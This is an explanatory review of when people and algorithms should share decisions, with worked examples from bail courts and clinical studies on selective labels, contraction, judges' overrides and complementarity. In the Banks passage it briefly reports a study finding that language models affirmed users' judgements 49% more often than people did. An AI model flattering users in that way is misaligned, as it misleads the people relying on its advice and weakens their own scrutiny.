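| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | Mostly or entirely algorithmic | Mostly or entirely human; algorithm used only where research shows a benefit |
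| **Untrustworthy algorithm** | Mostly or entirely human; algorithm used only where research shows a benefit | Entirely human |

Any plan that combines people and algorithms would need evidence that people can oversee the algorithm. Green suggests experiments with laypeople, then with practitioners, followed by monitoring after launch. The agency would publish its case, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar rule for surveillance technology, which city departments can't use until the City Council has discussed it in public and approved it.

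### Replies to Green

Woods's argument implies an objection to where Green puts the burden of proof. For Woods, the question is whether an algorithm does better than current methods, so a rule that examines proposed algorithms but not existing human decisions will protect some bad decisions. Green answers that an agency can still reform in other ways if its algorithm is rejected. That is true, but the agency may not do so after a long, failed attempt to win approval.

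Green's evidence is also mostly about catching errors, so it is a weaker argument against having a person hear objections. Green does criticise rights to human review after the fact, because they put the burden on people already harmed, who may lack the knowledge or money to complain. An agency could lighten that burden by contacting people before a harmful decision takes effect, when a mistake is easier to fix.

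In a more recent reply, *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) questions the picture of oversight as one person facing one machine. Banks accepts that oversight rules often fail to prevent harm, but argues that the quality of oversight depends on relationships among people. Professionals build expertise by consulting each other, and they need to work with developers and with the people their decisions affect. Banks expects AI advice to weaken some of these relationships, because a precise score or a convincing answer makes a colleague's opinion seem unnecessary. Banks also cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than people did.

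This theory comes from sociological research on expertise, and it needs a trial showing that teams organised this way catch more errors. But it does expose a gap in Green's testing plan. An experiment with laypeople recruited online can't show what a nurse would notice after talking to the ward sister, or what she would no longer notice if those conversations ended.

### How much to delegate

People and algorithms can share a decision to different degrees. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a four-step range set out by Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. Kentucky's bail system provides examples of the two middle steps.

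| Degree of delegation | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | Person | A judge sets bail from the case file |
| Prediction only | Person | Kentucky judges see whether a defendant is low, moderate or high risk |
| Prediction and recommendation | Person | Kentucky law also recommends no money bail for low and moderate risk |
| Rules dictate the outcome | Algorithm | A bank's system raises credit limits automatically |

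Adding a recommendation to a prediction can change decisions, even if it may look like a small change to the screen. In early 2011, 90% of Kentucky cases had a low or moderate risk score, yet judges released only 32% of those defendants without money bail. That June the state legislature passed the recommendation. The risk scores worked as before, so Albright could isolate the recommendation's effect by comparing defendants just below the high-risk cut-off, who got it, with those just above, much as Perdomo and colleagues did with Wisconsin students. Lenient decisions rose by 50% for defendants just below the cut-off and didn't change for those just above.

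Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges, because the legislature would now take some of the blame if a released defendant committed a crime. Blame in Detroit fell on front-line staff, whereas in Kentucky some of it moved to elected politicians, who had at least chosen the policy in public. An agency that adds a recommendation should therefore expect to answer for it, even though a judge still signs the order.

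A largely automated system can prepare a decision that takes effect only when a person approves it, or it can decide at once and offer a human review to anyone who objects. Under the ICO's draft guidance, the rules on automated decisions may not apply if a person properly examines the decision before approving it, but they still apply if a person reviews it only on request. An institution can also automate some cases and send the rest to staff, which requires a rule for telling them apart.

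## Comparing people with an algorithm on past cases

Before giving an algorithm any share of a decision, an agency will want to know whether the algorithm would have handled past cases better than the staff did. This is hard to check from the agency's records because the staff's decisions determined which outcomes those records include.

### Outcomes that nobody saw

A court never learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. Liu and colleagues point out that this is also true when a judge sets money bail that the defendant can't raise, instead of ordering detention. Machine learning researchers call recorded outcomes labels, and *selective labels* are those that exist only where an earlier decision allowed the outcome to happen.

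Missing outcomes do harm mainly because judges detain the people who worry them rather than people chosen at random, sometimes for reasons that aren't in the file. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) examines this problem in New York City's bail courts, and the working paper uses gang tattoos as an example. Suppose 100 young defendants look identical on file. A judge detains the 20 who have gang tattoos, 12 of whom would have missed court, and releases the other 80, 8 of whom do miss court. The records then show that 10% of the young defendants who were released missed court. An algorithm trained on those records would predict that 10 would miss court if the judge released all 100, but 20 would.

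The standard practice of reporting the algorithm's AUC on released defendants doesn't solve this. The New York model had an AUC of 0.707, but we can't tell from that whether it would improve on the judges, because the answer also depends on how well they already rank defendants. Even a poor model could help judges who released people by coin toss, and no model could help if their ranking were already perfect.

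Statisticians have standard ways to adjust for an unrepresentative sample, such as giving extra weight to the kinds of people it underrepresents. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that these methods often fail here, even when the algorithm has all the information the judge had. For example, if judges never release a certain kind of defendant, the sample has nobody of that kind to give extra weight to. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose filling some of the gaps by assuming that where decision-makers consistently refused a kind of case, they were right. That may help to train a model, but it can't show whether judges or the algorithm decide better, because it assumes the judges were right in exactly the cases where the two might disagree.

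Selective labels also weaken the older evidence comparing clinicians with formulas. Kleinberg and colleagues say that the classic comparisons, including work by Dawes, Faust and Meehl, largely did not address the problem. A study of hiring, for instance, might look only at the people who got the job. Meehl's tally may still be right, but it is hard to know how much of it would hold after correcting for selective labels.

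### Contraction

The gap in the data runs in only one direction. It is easy to say what would have happened if a court had detained someone it released: that person would not have missed court. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, introduced a method that takes advantage of this. They named it *contraction*, and it only ever shrinks the group of released defendants. It works as follows:

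1. Collect cases that reached different judges as if at random, so that each judge's defendants are alike on average.
2. Pick a lenient judge, whose many releases produced many recorded outcomes, and a stricter judge.
3. Using a model trained on other cases, score everyone the lenient judge released.
4. On paper, detain the highest-scoring of these people until the release rate matches the stricter judge's.
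5. Count the failures among those who remain, and compare them with the stricter judge's failures.

Suppose each judge sees 100 defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 fail to return to court. The stricter judge releases 80, of whom 14 fail to return. The algorithm picks the 10 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90. Because that judge released them, the records show whether they returned, and 7 did not.

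| Who decides | Released | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 90 | 18 |
| Stricter judge | 80 | 14 |
| Lenient judge, then the algorithm detains 10 more | 80 | 11 |
| Lenient judge, then a lottery detains 10 more | 80 | 16 (on average) |

The stricter judge detained ten more people than the lenient one and had four fewer failures. The algorithm gets seven fewer for the same number of detentions. A lottery would get two fewer, so the stricter judge has some skill at choosing whom to detain, just less than the algorithm. (With only 100 defendants each, a gap of three failures could easily be luck. Real studies need thousands.)

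The third row keeps the lenient judge's ten detentions and uses the algorithm only to choose whom else to detain. Contraction therefore can't evaluate an algorithm that would release people whom even the lenient judge detained.

### What contraction assumes

The judges need to have seen similar defendants. If the lenient judge works on weekday mornings and sees mostly shoplifters, while the stricter one works on Saturday nights and sees mostly assaults, the algorithm will get credit for the lenient judge's easier caseload. New York's courts didn't assign cases at random, so Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges only within the same borough, courthouse, year, month and day of the week. They found that within these groups, the defendants' recorded characteristics weren't systematically related to how lenient the judge was. This is reassuring, but the check can't cover characteristics that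 nobody recorded.

The judges also have to differ in leniency. If they all release 80% of defendants, none has a larger group of released defendants to contract. Individual judges may also have few cases, which makes their leniency hard to measure. *Leniency Designs* (2025), a guide to research that uses such differences, recommends a special estimator when there are many decision-makers, because the usual one works well only with a few.

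The same guide also requires that the choice of judge affect outcomes only through the decision being studied. This condition would fail if the lenient judge also sent released defendants to a supervision programme that reminded them of court dates. They would then miss fewer dates than if another judge had released them, and the algorithm would get some of the credit for the reminders.

The comparison assumes that the lenient judge is not unusually good at spotting danger that the file leaves out. If the ten people whom the lenient judge detained would all have failed, much of the credit for the 11 in the third row belongs to that judge. Kleinberg and colleagues tested for this by training a model only on defendants whom the most lenient judges had released. If those judges had screened out hidden risks, the model would have predicted too few failures among the people whom stricter judges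 released, but its predictions were about right.

*Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017) offers another way to check whether unrecorded information is distorting a comparison. It estimates what share of defendants would miss court under a simple release rule. Some judges agreed with the rule in nearly 80% of their cases, so most of the outcomes needed to evaluate it were already on record. The estimate was 12–14% for these judges and about the same for judges who agreed with the rule less often.

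Finally, the comparison has to avoid omitted payoff bias, which arises when it leaves out some of the decision-maker's goals. A stricter judge who detains people to protect witnesses could do worse than the algorithm on missed court dates and still be doing the job well. Given all these conditions, *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) reasonably calls contraction a heuristic. That paper treats the assignment of cases to decision-makers as a natural experiment and formally analyses what can be learned from the incomplete records.

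### The New York bail study

Kleinberg and colleagues had data on 758,027 defendants who were arrested between 2008 and 2013 and whose cases reached a release decision. Judges released 73.6% of them, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date. The researchers trained a model made of many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Its inputs were the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, but not race. The judges already had a recommendation from a six-item checklist, so the study compared the model with judges who had a simple tool.

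The judges' decisions were most at odds with the model's predictions among the riskiest defendants. Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released then missed court. This alone doesn't show that the judges made mistakes, because they might have recognised the risk but thought jail was so harmful that only a higher risk could justify it.

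Contraction can distinguish between these explanations, because judges who rank defendants well but have a high threshold should start with the riskiest people when they become stricter. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. If the second group had chosen its extra detentions by predicted risk, all of them would have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third did. The extra detentions reduced missed court dates by 9.9%, whereas the model's choices would have reduced them by 20.1%. The model could have matched the judges' reduction by detaining only 2.8 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient group did.

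The study's best-known figures come from a simulation in which the model decides every case, including releasing some people whom judges had jailed. When the model jailed people at the same rate as the judges, crime fell by 24.7%. Alternatively, it could jail 41.9% fewer people without raising the crime rate. "Crime" here means missing a court date, the only risk that New York law told judges to consider. The model would also have reduced re-arrests by 11.1% and re-arrests for violent crime by 15%. The simplest version left the minority share of the jail population almost unchanged (90.1%, compared with 88.9% under the judges), and the researchers report that other versions could reduce racial disparities while keeping the gains.

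This simulation needs outcomes that nobody observed. Kleinberg and colleagues filled them in by assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar files. This assumption fails in the tattoo example, but they thought it didn't matter too much, for two reasons. First, most of the gain came from jailing risky people whom judges had released, and those outcomes are on record. Second, even under the extreme assumption that everyone whom the most lenient judges would have detained was certain to miss court, 58% of the reduction in crime and 44% of the reduction in jailing remained. I would put more weight on these bounds than on the headline figures.

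The same pattern appeared, with smaller gains, in data on 151,461 people facing felony charges in 40 large urban counties. The model could have reduced crime there by 18.8% or jailing by 24.5%.

### Why simulated gains are not gains in use

The New York simulation assumes that judges follow every recommendation. Kleinberg and colleagues say their data can't show whether judges would. The gains would shrink if judges overrode the model in the wrong cases, and could grow if they overrode it only when they knew something important. The simulation also reduces bail to a choice between release and jail, while judges have to set conditions and guess what a defendant can afford to pay.

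Recommendations can also change decisions for reasons that have little to do with better predictions, as *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) found in Kentucky. Measuring the effect of recommendations in practice requires an experiment, such as the Wisconsin trial that randomised whether judges saw a bail score.

### The averaging trap

The 24.7% figure compares one model, using one threshold, with all of New York's judges pooled. Pooling people who use different thresholds understates their skill, as with the cautious and less cautious doctors in the pre-pregnancy example. It can even make them look worse than a model that each of them outperforms.

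The reason lies in the shape of the ROC curve, which plots the share of positive cases that a decision-maker catches against the share of negative cases they flag by mistake, as their threshold changes. For anyone who uses their information well, this curve is concave: it rises steeply and then flattens. A strict threshold flags only the clearest cases, and each step down from it adds more false alarms for every extra case caught. The average of two points on the curve lies on the straight line between them, which is below the curve. In symbols, if a decision-maker with false alarm rate α catches a share f(α) of positive cases, and f is concave, then

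average of f(α) < f(average of α)

whenever the decision-makers' false alarm rates differ and the curve bends between them. This is Jensen's inequality, and Feng and colleagues observe that the research literature had mostly overlooked what it implies for contests between people and machines.

Suppose a model catches a share of positive cases equal to the square root of its false alarm rate. Two doctors with equal caseloads each have some private information, so each does better than the model at their own threshold.

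| | False alarm rate | Positive cases caught | Caught by the model at the same false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious about flagging | 4% | 24% | 20% |
| Quick to flag | 64% | 83% | 80% |
| Average of the two | 34% | 53.5% | 58% |

A researcher who saw only the bottom row would conclude that the model should replace both doctors. Feng and colleagues warn that this objection applies to well-known comparisons in skin cancer, eye disease and heart rhythms, and to the New York bail study.

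The bail study partly addresses the trap. Its contraction test groups judges with similar release rates, and its model also did better than each of the 25 judges with the most cases. But some of the 24.7% probably comes from applying one threshold to everybody. That consistency isn't evidence that the model ranks defendants better, though a court might well want it.

Comparing each person with the model separately is the obvious remedy, but data on each person are scarce. In the Chinese pre-pregnancy check-ups, the median doctor had about 400 diagnoses. Fewer than 5% of births were abnormal, so there were typically fewer than 20 abnormal births from which to judge how many a doctor catches. Feng and colleagues allowed for this uncertainty and concluded, with 95% credibility, that their model outperformed 46.1% of doctors. The other doctors weren't necessarily better than the model, since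 there may have been too little data to tell for many of them. Giving the model only the outperformed doctors' cases raised the share of abnormal births caught by 46.6% and lowered the false alarm rate by 10.1%.

Even this doesn't remove the problem entirely, because one person can use several thresholds. A doctor who flags older patients at a lower risk than younger ones will fall below their own best curve, for the same reason as the pair in the table.

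### Judges who override a recommendation

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compares individual judges with an algorithm they were already using. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The algorithm gave defendants points for factors such as age and past arrests, and recommended detaining about 16% of them. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

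A judge might override the algorithm because they want to release more people or fewer, or because they disagree about who is dangerous. To isolate the second reason, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct (missed court dates or new arrests) there would have been if the court had released the 85% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who only wanted a different release rate would match the algorithm, so any difference comes from choosing different people.

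Some of that lowest-scoring 85% had stayed in jail, so the researchers had to estimate how those defendants would have behaved if released. For all defendants below a given score, they plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among those released. They then extended the line through these points to a release rate of 100%, where no outcomes would be missing. This assumes that judges see similar defendants, after adjusting for shift and time, and that the line stays straight where there are few judges to confirm it. Many judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the line usually didn't have to extend far. Without using the assignment of judges, the researchers could have concluded only that somewhere between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm, depending on what they assumed about detained defendants.

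The estimate was 90% with the extrapolation. On average, judges' choices raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than they would have by picking the same number of people at random. The results were similar when the researchers counted only violent offences or weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society.

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, but that estimate has a standard error of 6.1 points, so the true share could be close to zero or around one in five. The evidence that judges differ in skill is stronger. Judges who did well relative to the algorithm in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too, with a correlation of 0.64 after correcting for noise.

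### What distinguishes the better judges

Angelova and colleagues sorted the judges into a high-skill and a low-skill group. They counted a judge as high-skill unless there was at least a 90% probability that the judge did worse than the algorithm, so the high-skill group probably includes some judges who don't beat the algorithm.

The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and used its inputs in much the same way, but they differed in how they used other information. Low-skill judges were especially reluctant to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, though neither predicted misconduct very well. They also gave too little weight to predictive warnings from pretrial staff, such as those about a threat to a victim.

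Low-skill judges also reacted to other people's cases. After a hearing for someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for unrelated defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts. High-skill judges' release rate barely changed. In a survey that 28 judges answered, the high-skill judges put less weight on race than the low-skill judges did, and more on mental health, drug use and what a defendant could afford.

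Angelova and colleagues then modeled each group's habits, using the information available to the algorithm to predict whom the judges would release. High-skill judges made better decisions than their model, so their departures from habit seem to have reflected real knowledge. Low-skill judges made worse decisions than their model, as did New York's judges as a whole in the earlier study by Kleinberg and colleagues.

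Some of the high-skill judges' advantage may come from the release conditions they set rather than from better prediction. They set money bail less often and were more likely to require supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems. If treatment keeps people out of trouble, the defendants these judges release would commit less misconduct even if their colleagues released exactly the same people.

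The judges in this city usually made up their minds from a written report before a video hearing of less than five minutes. A judge who questions the defendant and hears from both lawyers may learn more useful information, or may just have more opportunities to be misled. A court also couldn't easily identify its better judges from their CVs. Experience, party, gender, race and a law degree didn't predict skill. Police work was the only background that did, and judges who had done it were less likely to be in the high-skill group. The court would have to measure performance directly, and even with more than three years of data, Angelova and colleagues considered most of their estimates for individual judges too imprecise to rely on.

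## Working out whether a combination can beat its better member

An algorithm that beats most judges on past cases might do better still with a judge's help, in which case the pair would achieve complementarity. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, sets out the usual formal definition. Let L_P be the person's average loss (the cost of their errors) on a set of cases, L_A the algorithm's and L_J the joint system's. Complementarity means that

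L_J < min(L_P, L_A).

If all errors are equally bad, the joint system has to get more cases right than its better member. Whether it can depends on which cases each member gets wrong, not just how many.

### The break-even rule for overrides

Suppose a person and an algorithm each judge the same 100 yes-or-no cases.

| | Algorithm right | Algorithm wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person right** | 70 | 10 |
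| **Person wrong** | 15 | 5 |

The person gets 80 of 100 cases right and the algorithm gets 85. Both are wrong on five cases, so someone who always picked the right answer when the two disagreed would get 95 right.

Now let the person see the algorithm's answer and make the final decision. If they accept any answer the two share, they can change the result only in the 25 disagreements. Let g be the number of good overrides (the person keeps their own answer and is right) and b the number of bad ones (the person rejects a correct answer). The joint score is

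70 + g + (15 − b) = 85 + g − b.

The pair therefore beats the algorithm only if g is larger than b. A person who keeps all 10 good overrides but rejects 6 of the algorithm's 15 correct answers reaches 89. A person who keeps 6 and rejects 8 reaches 83, which is better than working alone but worse than leaving everything to the algorithm. The first person's overrides were right 10 times out of 16, and the second's 6 times out of 14. Overriding breaks even when half of the overrides are right, as in Meehl's argument about broken legs.

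The rule gets harder to satisfy as the algorithm improves. In this example, only the algorithm is right in 15 cases and only the person is right in 10. The share of those 10 cases in which the person keeps their own answer therefore has to be more than 1.5 times the share of the 15 in which they do. With a better algorithm, the numbers might be 30 and 5, and the ratio would have to be more than six, even though the person's own judgement had not got worse.

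How often a person must be right for their overrides to help depends on how bad each kind of error is. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, overriding a recommendation not to act helps on average when the person is right more than one time in ten, while overriding a recommendation to act helps only when they are right more than nine times in ten. A hospital that tracks one success rate for all overrides would combine two groups with different thresholds.

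In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) call the break-even condition Human Correction. They pair it with Algorithmic Correction, which holds if people who switch from their own answer to the algorithm's are right to do so more than half the time. They prove that if the person always keeps an answer that the algorithm shares, the pair beats both members if and only if both conditions hold. When the algorithm is the more accurate member, Human Correction alone is enough.

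Ferrario suggests that high-stakes work may call for a stricter benchmark, the score from taking the better of the two answers in every case, which is 95 here. Choosing between the two answers can match that score but never beat it. The benchmark seems more useful as an upper limit than as a pass mark, since a pair that scored 89 would still be well worth having.

### How much the errors overlap

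The same two accuracy scores are compatible with very different ceilings.

| Pattern of errors | Both right | Only person right | Only algorithm right | Both wrong | Perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person wrong whenever the algorithm is | 80 | 0 | 5 | 15 | 85 |
| The example above | 70 | 10 | 15 | 5 | 95 |
| Errors unrelated | 68 | 12 | 17 | 3 | 97 |
| Never wrong together | 65 | 15 | 20 | 0 | 100 |

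In the top row the person has nothing to add, however wisely they choose.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, measured this overlap for image recognition. They applied four levels of distortion to 1,200 photographs and had 145 people and five neural networks sort them into 16 categories, such as bears and ovens. After accounting for the correct answer, they found a correlation of about 0.4 between a person's confidence and a network's, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. People and networks therefore tended to have difficulty with different pictures.

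A statistical model then combined the answers of two people, two networks, or one of each. A mixed pair could beat both other kinds of pair, even when one of its members was the weaker classifier. This standard differs from the one defined above because it compares pairs with pairs. The mixed pair did better only if the person and the network were close in accuracy. If their errors were less correlated, the gap could be somewhat larger, but even unrelated errors would not make up for a very large one.

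Confidence ratings helped a lot. On the most distorted images, mixed pairs scored 74.8% when the model used each member's confidence and typical mistakes, and 63.6% when it used only their answers. The model had learned from past data how far to trust each member, which a doctor looking at a risk score usually hasn't done.

How much the errors of people and language models overlap varies by task. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, compared people's forecasts with those of GPT-5, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced. The errors correlated at 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, and at 0.22 on predicted results of social science experiments. Part of the 0.96 probably reflects surprises no forecaster could have foreseen, since these push everyone's errors in the same direction. Byun and Wilder also tried prompts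 that told the model to think differently from people, and only one attempt made the correlation negative.

Negative correlation between the person's errors and the algorithm's matters when the person doesn't know how good the algorithm is. This is the case in many hospitals, where the software changes more often than anyone checks it. If the algorithm's errors tend to be in the opposite direction from the person's, a cautious rule can provably do better than the person alone. If they tend to be in the same direction, the same guarantee requires a better algorithm or a worse person.

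### Rules for combining two judgements

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, ask when a weighted average of two performances can beat both. In their model, as Ferrario summarises it, cases fall into different kinds, and within each kind the joint error rate lies between the person's and the algorithm's. The pair then cannot beat its better member if one member is at least as good as the other on every kind of case, or if each member's error rate is the same for all kinds.

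Suppose half of a clinic's patients are children and half are adults. The doctor is wrong on 10% of children and 30% of adults, and the algorithm on 25% of children and 5% of adults. Overall, the doctor's error rate is 20% and the algorithm's is 15%. If the pair's error rate in each group is halfway between the two members' rates, its overall rate is 17.5%, worse than the algorithm's. If it is three-quarters of the way from the worse member's rate to the better member's, the overall rate falls to 12.5%. The pair can beat the algorithm here only because the doctor is more accurate on children.

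The model makes a strong assumption that joint error rates lie between those of the two members. A perfect selector violates it in the 100-case example, erring 5% of the time, less than either member. The model fits someone who knows which kinds of case the algorithm is good at but can't tell which of its answers within a kind are wrong.

The top row of the overlap table shows that accuracy scores alone can't guarantee a gain. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves a stronger result. Suppose both members give a calibrated probability in every case, and a fixed rule turns the two numbers into a yes or no. Unless the rule essentially always follows the same member, it will do worse than the less accurate member in some situations. This applies to averaging the probabilities and to following the more confident member.

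These 100 invented cases show how both of those rules can fail.

| Person's estimate | Algorithm's estimate | Cases | Positive outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 40 | 40 |
| 80% | 40% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 80% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | 40 | 20 |

The person and the algorithm are both calibrated. Of the 50 cases to which the person gives an 80% chance of being positive, 40 are positive, and of the 50 to which they give 40%, 20 are. The same is true of the algorithm. Each alone would get 70 of the 100 cases right by answering yes whenever its estimate is above 50%. They disagree on 20 cases, all of them negative, with one estimate at 80% and the other at 40%. Averaging gives 60%, so the answer is yes. Following the more confident member also gives yes, since 80% is further from 50% than 40% is. Either rule therefore gets all 20 wrong and only 60 of the 100 cases right.

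One member's 80% estimates are calibrated across all cases, but not across the cases where the other member estimates 40%. Anyone with records of both members' estimates and the outcomes would notice this, answer yes only when both estimates are 80%, and get 80 cases right. Peng and colleagues conclude that a guarantee needs either such data or a reason to believe the two members' errors are independent.

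The theorem has one exception, which is that it is always safe to follow a calibrated member who is completely certain. An institution could therefore let one member decide everything and have the other step in only for obvious mistakes, which is close to what Meehl had in mind. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that averaging usually fails. It also covers rules that use only two numbers, whereas a doctor can also look at the patient.

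### Counting the same evidence twice

People combining their own opinion with an algorithm's often overlook that both may rest on the same facts. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) give the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of patients. A doctor and an algorithm each flag 70% of those who have it and 1% of those who don't. One flag raises the probability of disease to 6.5%, and two independent flags raise it to 83.1%. But if both flags come from the same shadow on an X-ray, the second adds very little. A doctor who takes it as independent confirmation could treat someone who is probably healthy.

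Amin and colleagues built a model of people who make this mistake every time. The person and the algorithm each draw on pieces of evidence from a common pool, and the overlap λ is the share of the algorithm's evidence that the person already has. Let τ_P and τ_A be the precision of the person's and the algorithm's information (one divided by its variance), and τ_0 the precision of what anyone would know beforehand. If λ is below one half, seeing the advice always improves the person's estimates. Above one half, it improves them only if

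τ_A > (τ_0 + τ_P)(2λ − 1).

With weaker advice, the person does worse than they would alone, because double counting hurts more than the new evidence helps. When the algorithm is very strong, the person's input mostly makes its estimates worse.

Suppose the person already knows two-thirds of the algorithm's evidence, and τ_0 and τ_P are both 1. The pair then beats both members only if the algorithm's precision is between about 0.67 and 1.11. If the overlap is above three-quarters, the pair can't beat both members at any level of precision. As in the image study, the useful range is narrow and lies around the point where the members are equally good.

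*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) finds that when a weak algorithm's information overlaps heavily with the person's, trusting it less than it deserves can reduce the damage from double counting. The usual advice to trust an algorithm exactly as much as it deserves can therefore fail. This result assumes an idealised decision-maker, but real experts do double count. According to *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and neglected the overlap with their own information.

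### Seven clinical studies

Campagner and colleagues checked their conditions against seven sets of medical data. In each study, clinicians gave an answer, saw the algorithm's advice and then gave a final answer, so the records show who was right at every stage. The last column below, calculated from the published counts, shows how often clinicians were right when they kept their own answer after the algorithm disagreed.

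| Task | Clinicians alone | Algorithm alone | Final decision | Overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Heart traces (ECGs) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Endoscopy: bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Endoscopy: inflamed lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Endoscopy: ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Endoscopy: colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |
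| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |

The pair beat both members in the last three studies, the only ones in which overrides were right more than half the time. In the other four, the algorithm was more accurate than the clinicians, and their input lowered its score.

Campagner and colleagues call this pattern a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong algorithm discourages people from stepping in to correct it. But by their own counts, rejecting correct advice seems to have done more harm in these studies than deferring to the algorithm. In the four failures, clinicians kept between 85% and 91% of their good overrides, but they also rejected between 59% and 84% of the correct advice they got when their first answer was wrong. In the colorectal study, where the pair did well, clinicians kept only 64% of their good overrides but rejected just 23% of the correct advice.

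Having to commit to an answer beforehand may have made clinicians less willing to change it. Five of the studies, including all four failures, also used simulated advice rather than a working tool. Since nobody assigned these features at random, we can't tell from seven studies which ones mattered.

People sometimes depart from an answer that they and the algorithm share. Clinicians reading the spinal X-rays did so 26 times, correcting 10 errors and replacing 16 right answers with wrong ones. The break-even rule still works if it counts every departure from the algorithm's advice. In this case, 55 departures were right and 25 were wrong.

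### What experiments find on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. It used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

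Combinations beat people alone by 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but did worse than the better member by 0.23 (interval 0.07 to 0.39). In the average experiment, using the more accurate member alone would have been better. Beating people alone is easier. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that when the AI is more accurate, a person can do it by following the AI every time, which leaves only a legal or ethical reason to include the person.

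Results varied widely around the average, and the biggest difference depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination beat both members by 0.46 when people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. One research team found both patterns in experiments that used the same design and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People identifying fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, still below the AI's own 73%. People classifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI.

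Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it. That is plausible, but the break-even rule predicts some of the pattern even if everyone judges advice equally well, because a more accurate algorithm leaves people fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to overrule by mistake.

The type of task mattered too. Combinations did 0.27 worse than their better member when choosing from a fixed set of options, and 0.19 better when creating something, such as text or images, though that gain could be due to chance (interval −0.09 to 0.48). About 85% of the results came from choice tasks, so the overall average mostly reflects the kind of decision courts and hospitals make. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no detectable difference. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of a task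 in advance, too few to say whether that helps.

The studies in this review end in June 2023, and few involved generative AI. The same researchers have since built a system in which AI agents find, read and pool new experiments. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports the system's findings up to 26 October 2026, covering 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI. The combination beat people alone by 0.53 but still fell short of the better member by 0.35 (interval 0.18 to 0.52), so better models have not removed the problem.

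Fewer than one in ten of those results could be used to test for complementarity, because most experiments never measured how the AI performed alone. The 0.35 comes from 54 experiments, and it shrinks to 0.20 without eight outliers. The researchers checked the AI agents' work on only 30 papers per stage. Within these limits, dividing a task between people and AI was associated with better results against both benchmarks. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, unlike in the earlier review. Neither finding shows cause and effect, since experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

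Readers also need to check which benchmark a study uses. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports "synergy" of 16 to 24 percentage points, but measures it against people working alone. More surprisingly, people gained even from an AI that scored below the typical person, and on questions that the AI couldn't answer by itself. Skill at working with AI was only moderately related to skill at working alone, so an institution can't assume that the staff who do best alone will get the most from an algorithm.

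### Estimating the table from a pilot

A hospital can't predict its own results from these averages, but it can estimate them with a pilot. A cheap first step is to have staff judge past cases without seeing the algorithm's answers, run the algorithm on the same cases, and count how many both got right, only the staff got right, only the algorithm got right, and neither got right. If there are hardly any cases that only the staff got right, the hospital can stop there, because no way of presenting the advice will make the pair much better than the algorithm alone. Otherwise, the hospital can divide the number that only the algorithm got right by the number that only the staff got right to see how selective staff must be in overriding the algorithm for the pair to beat it.

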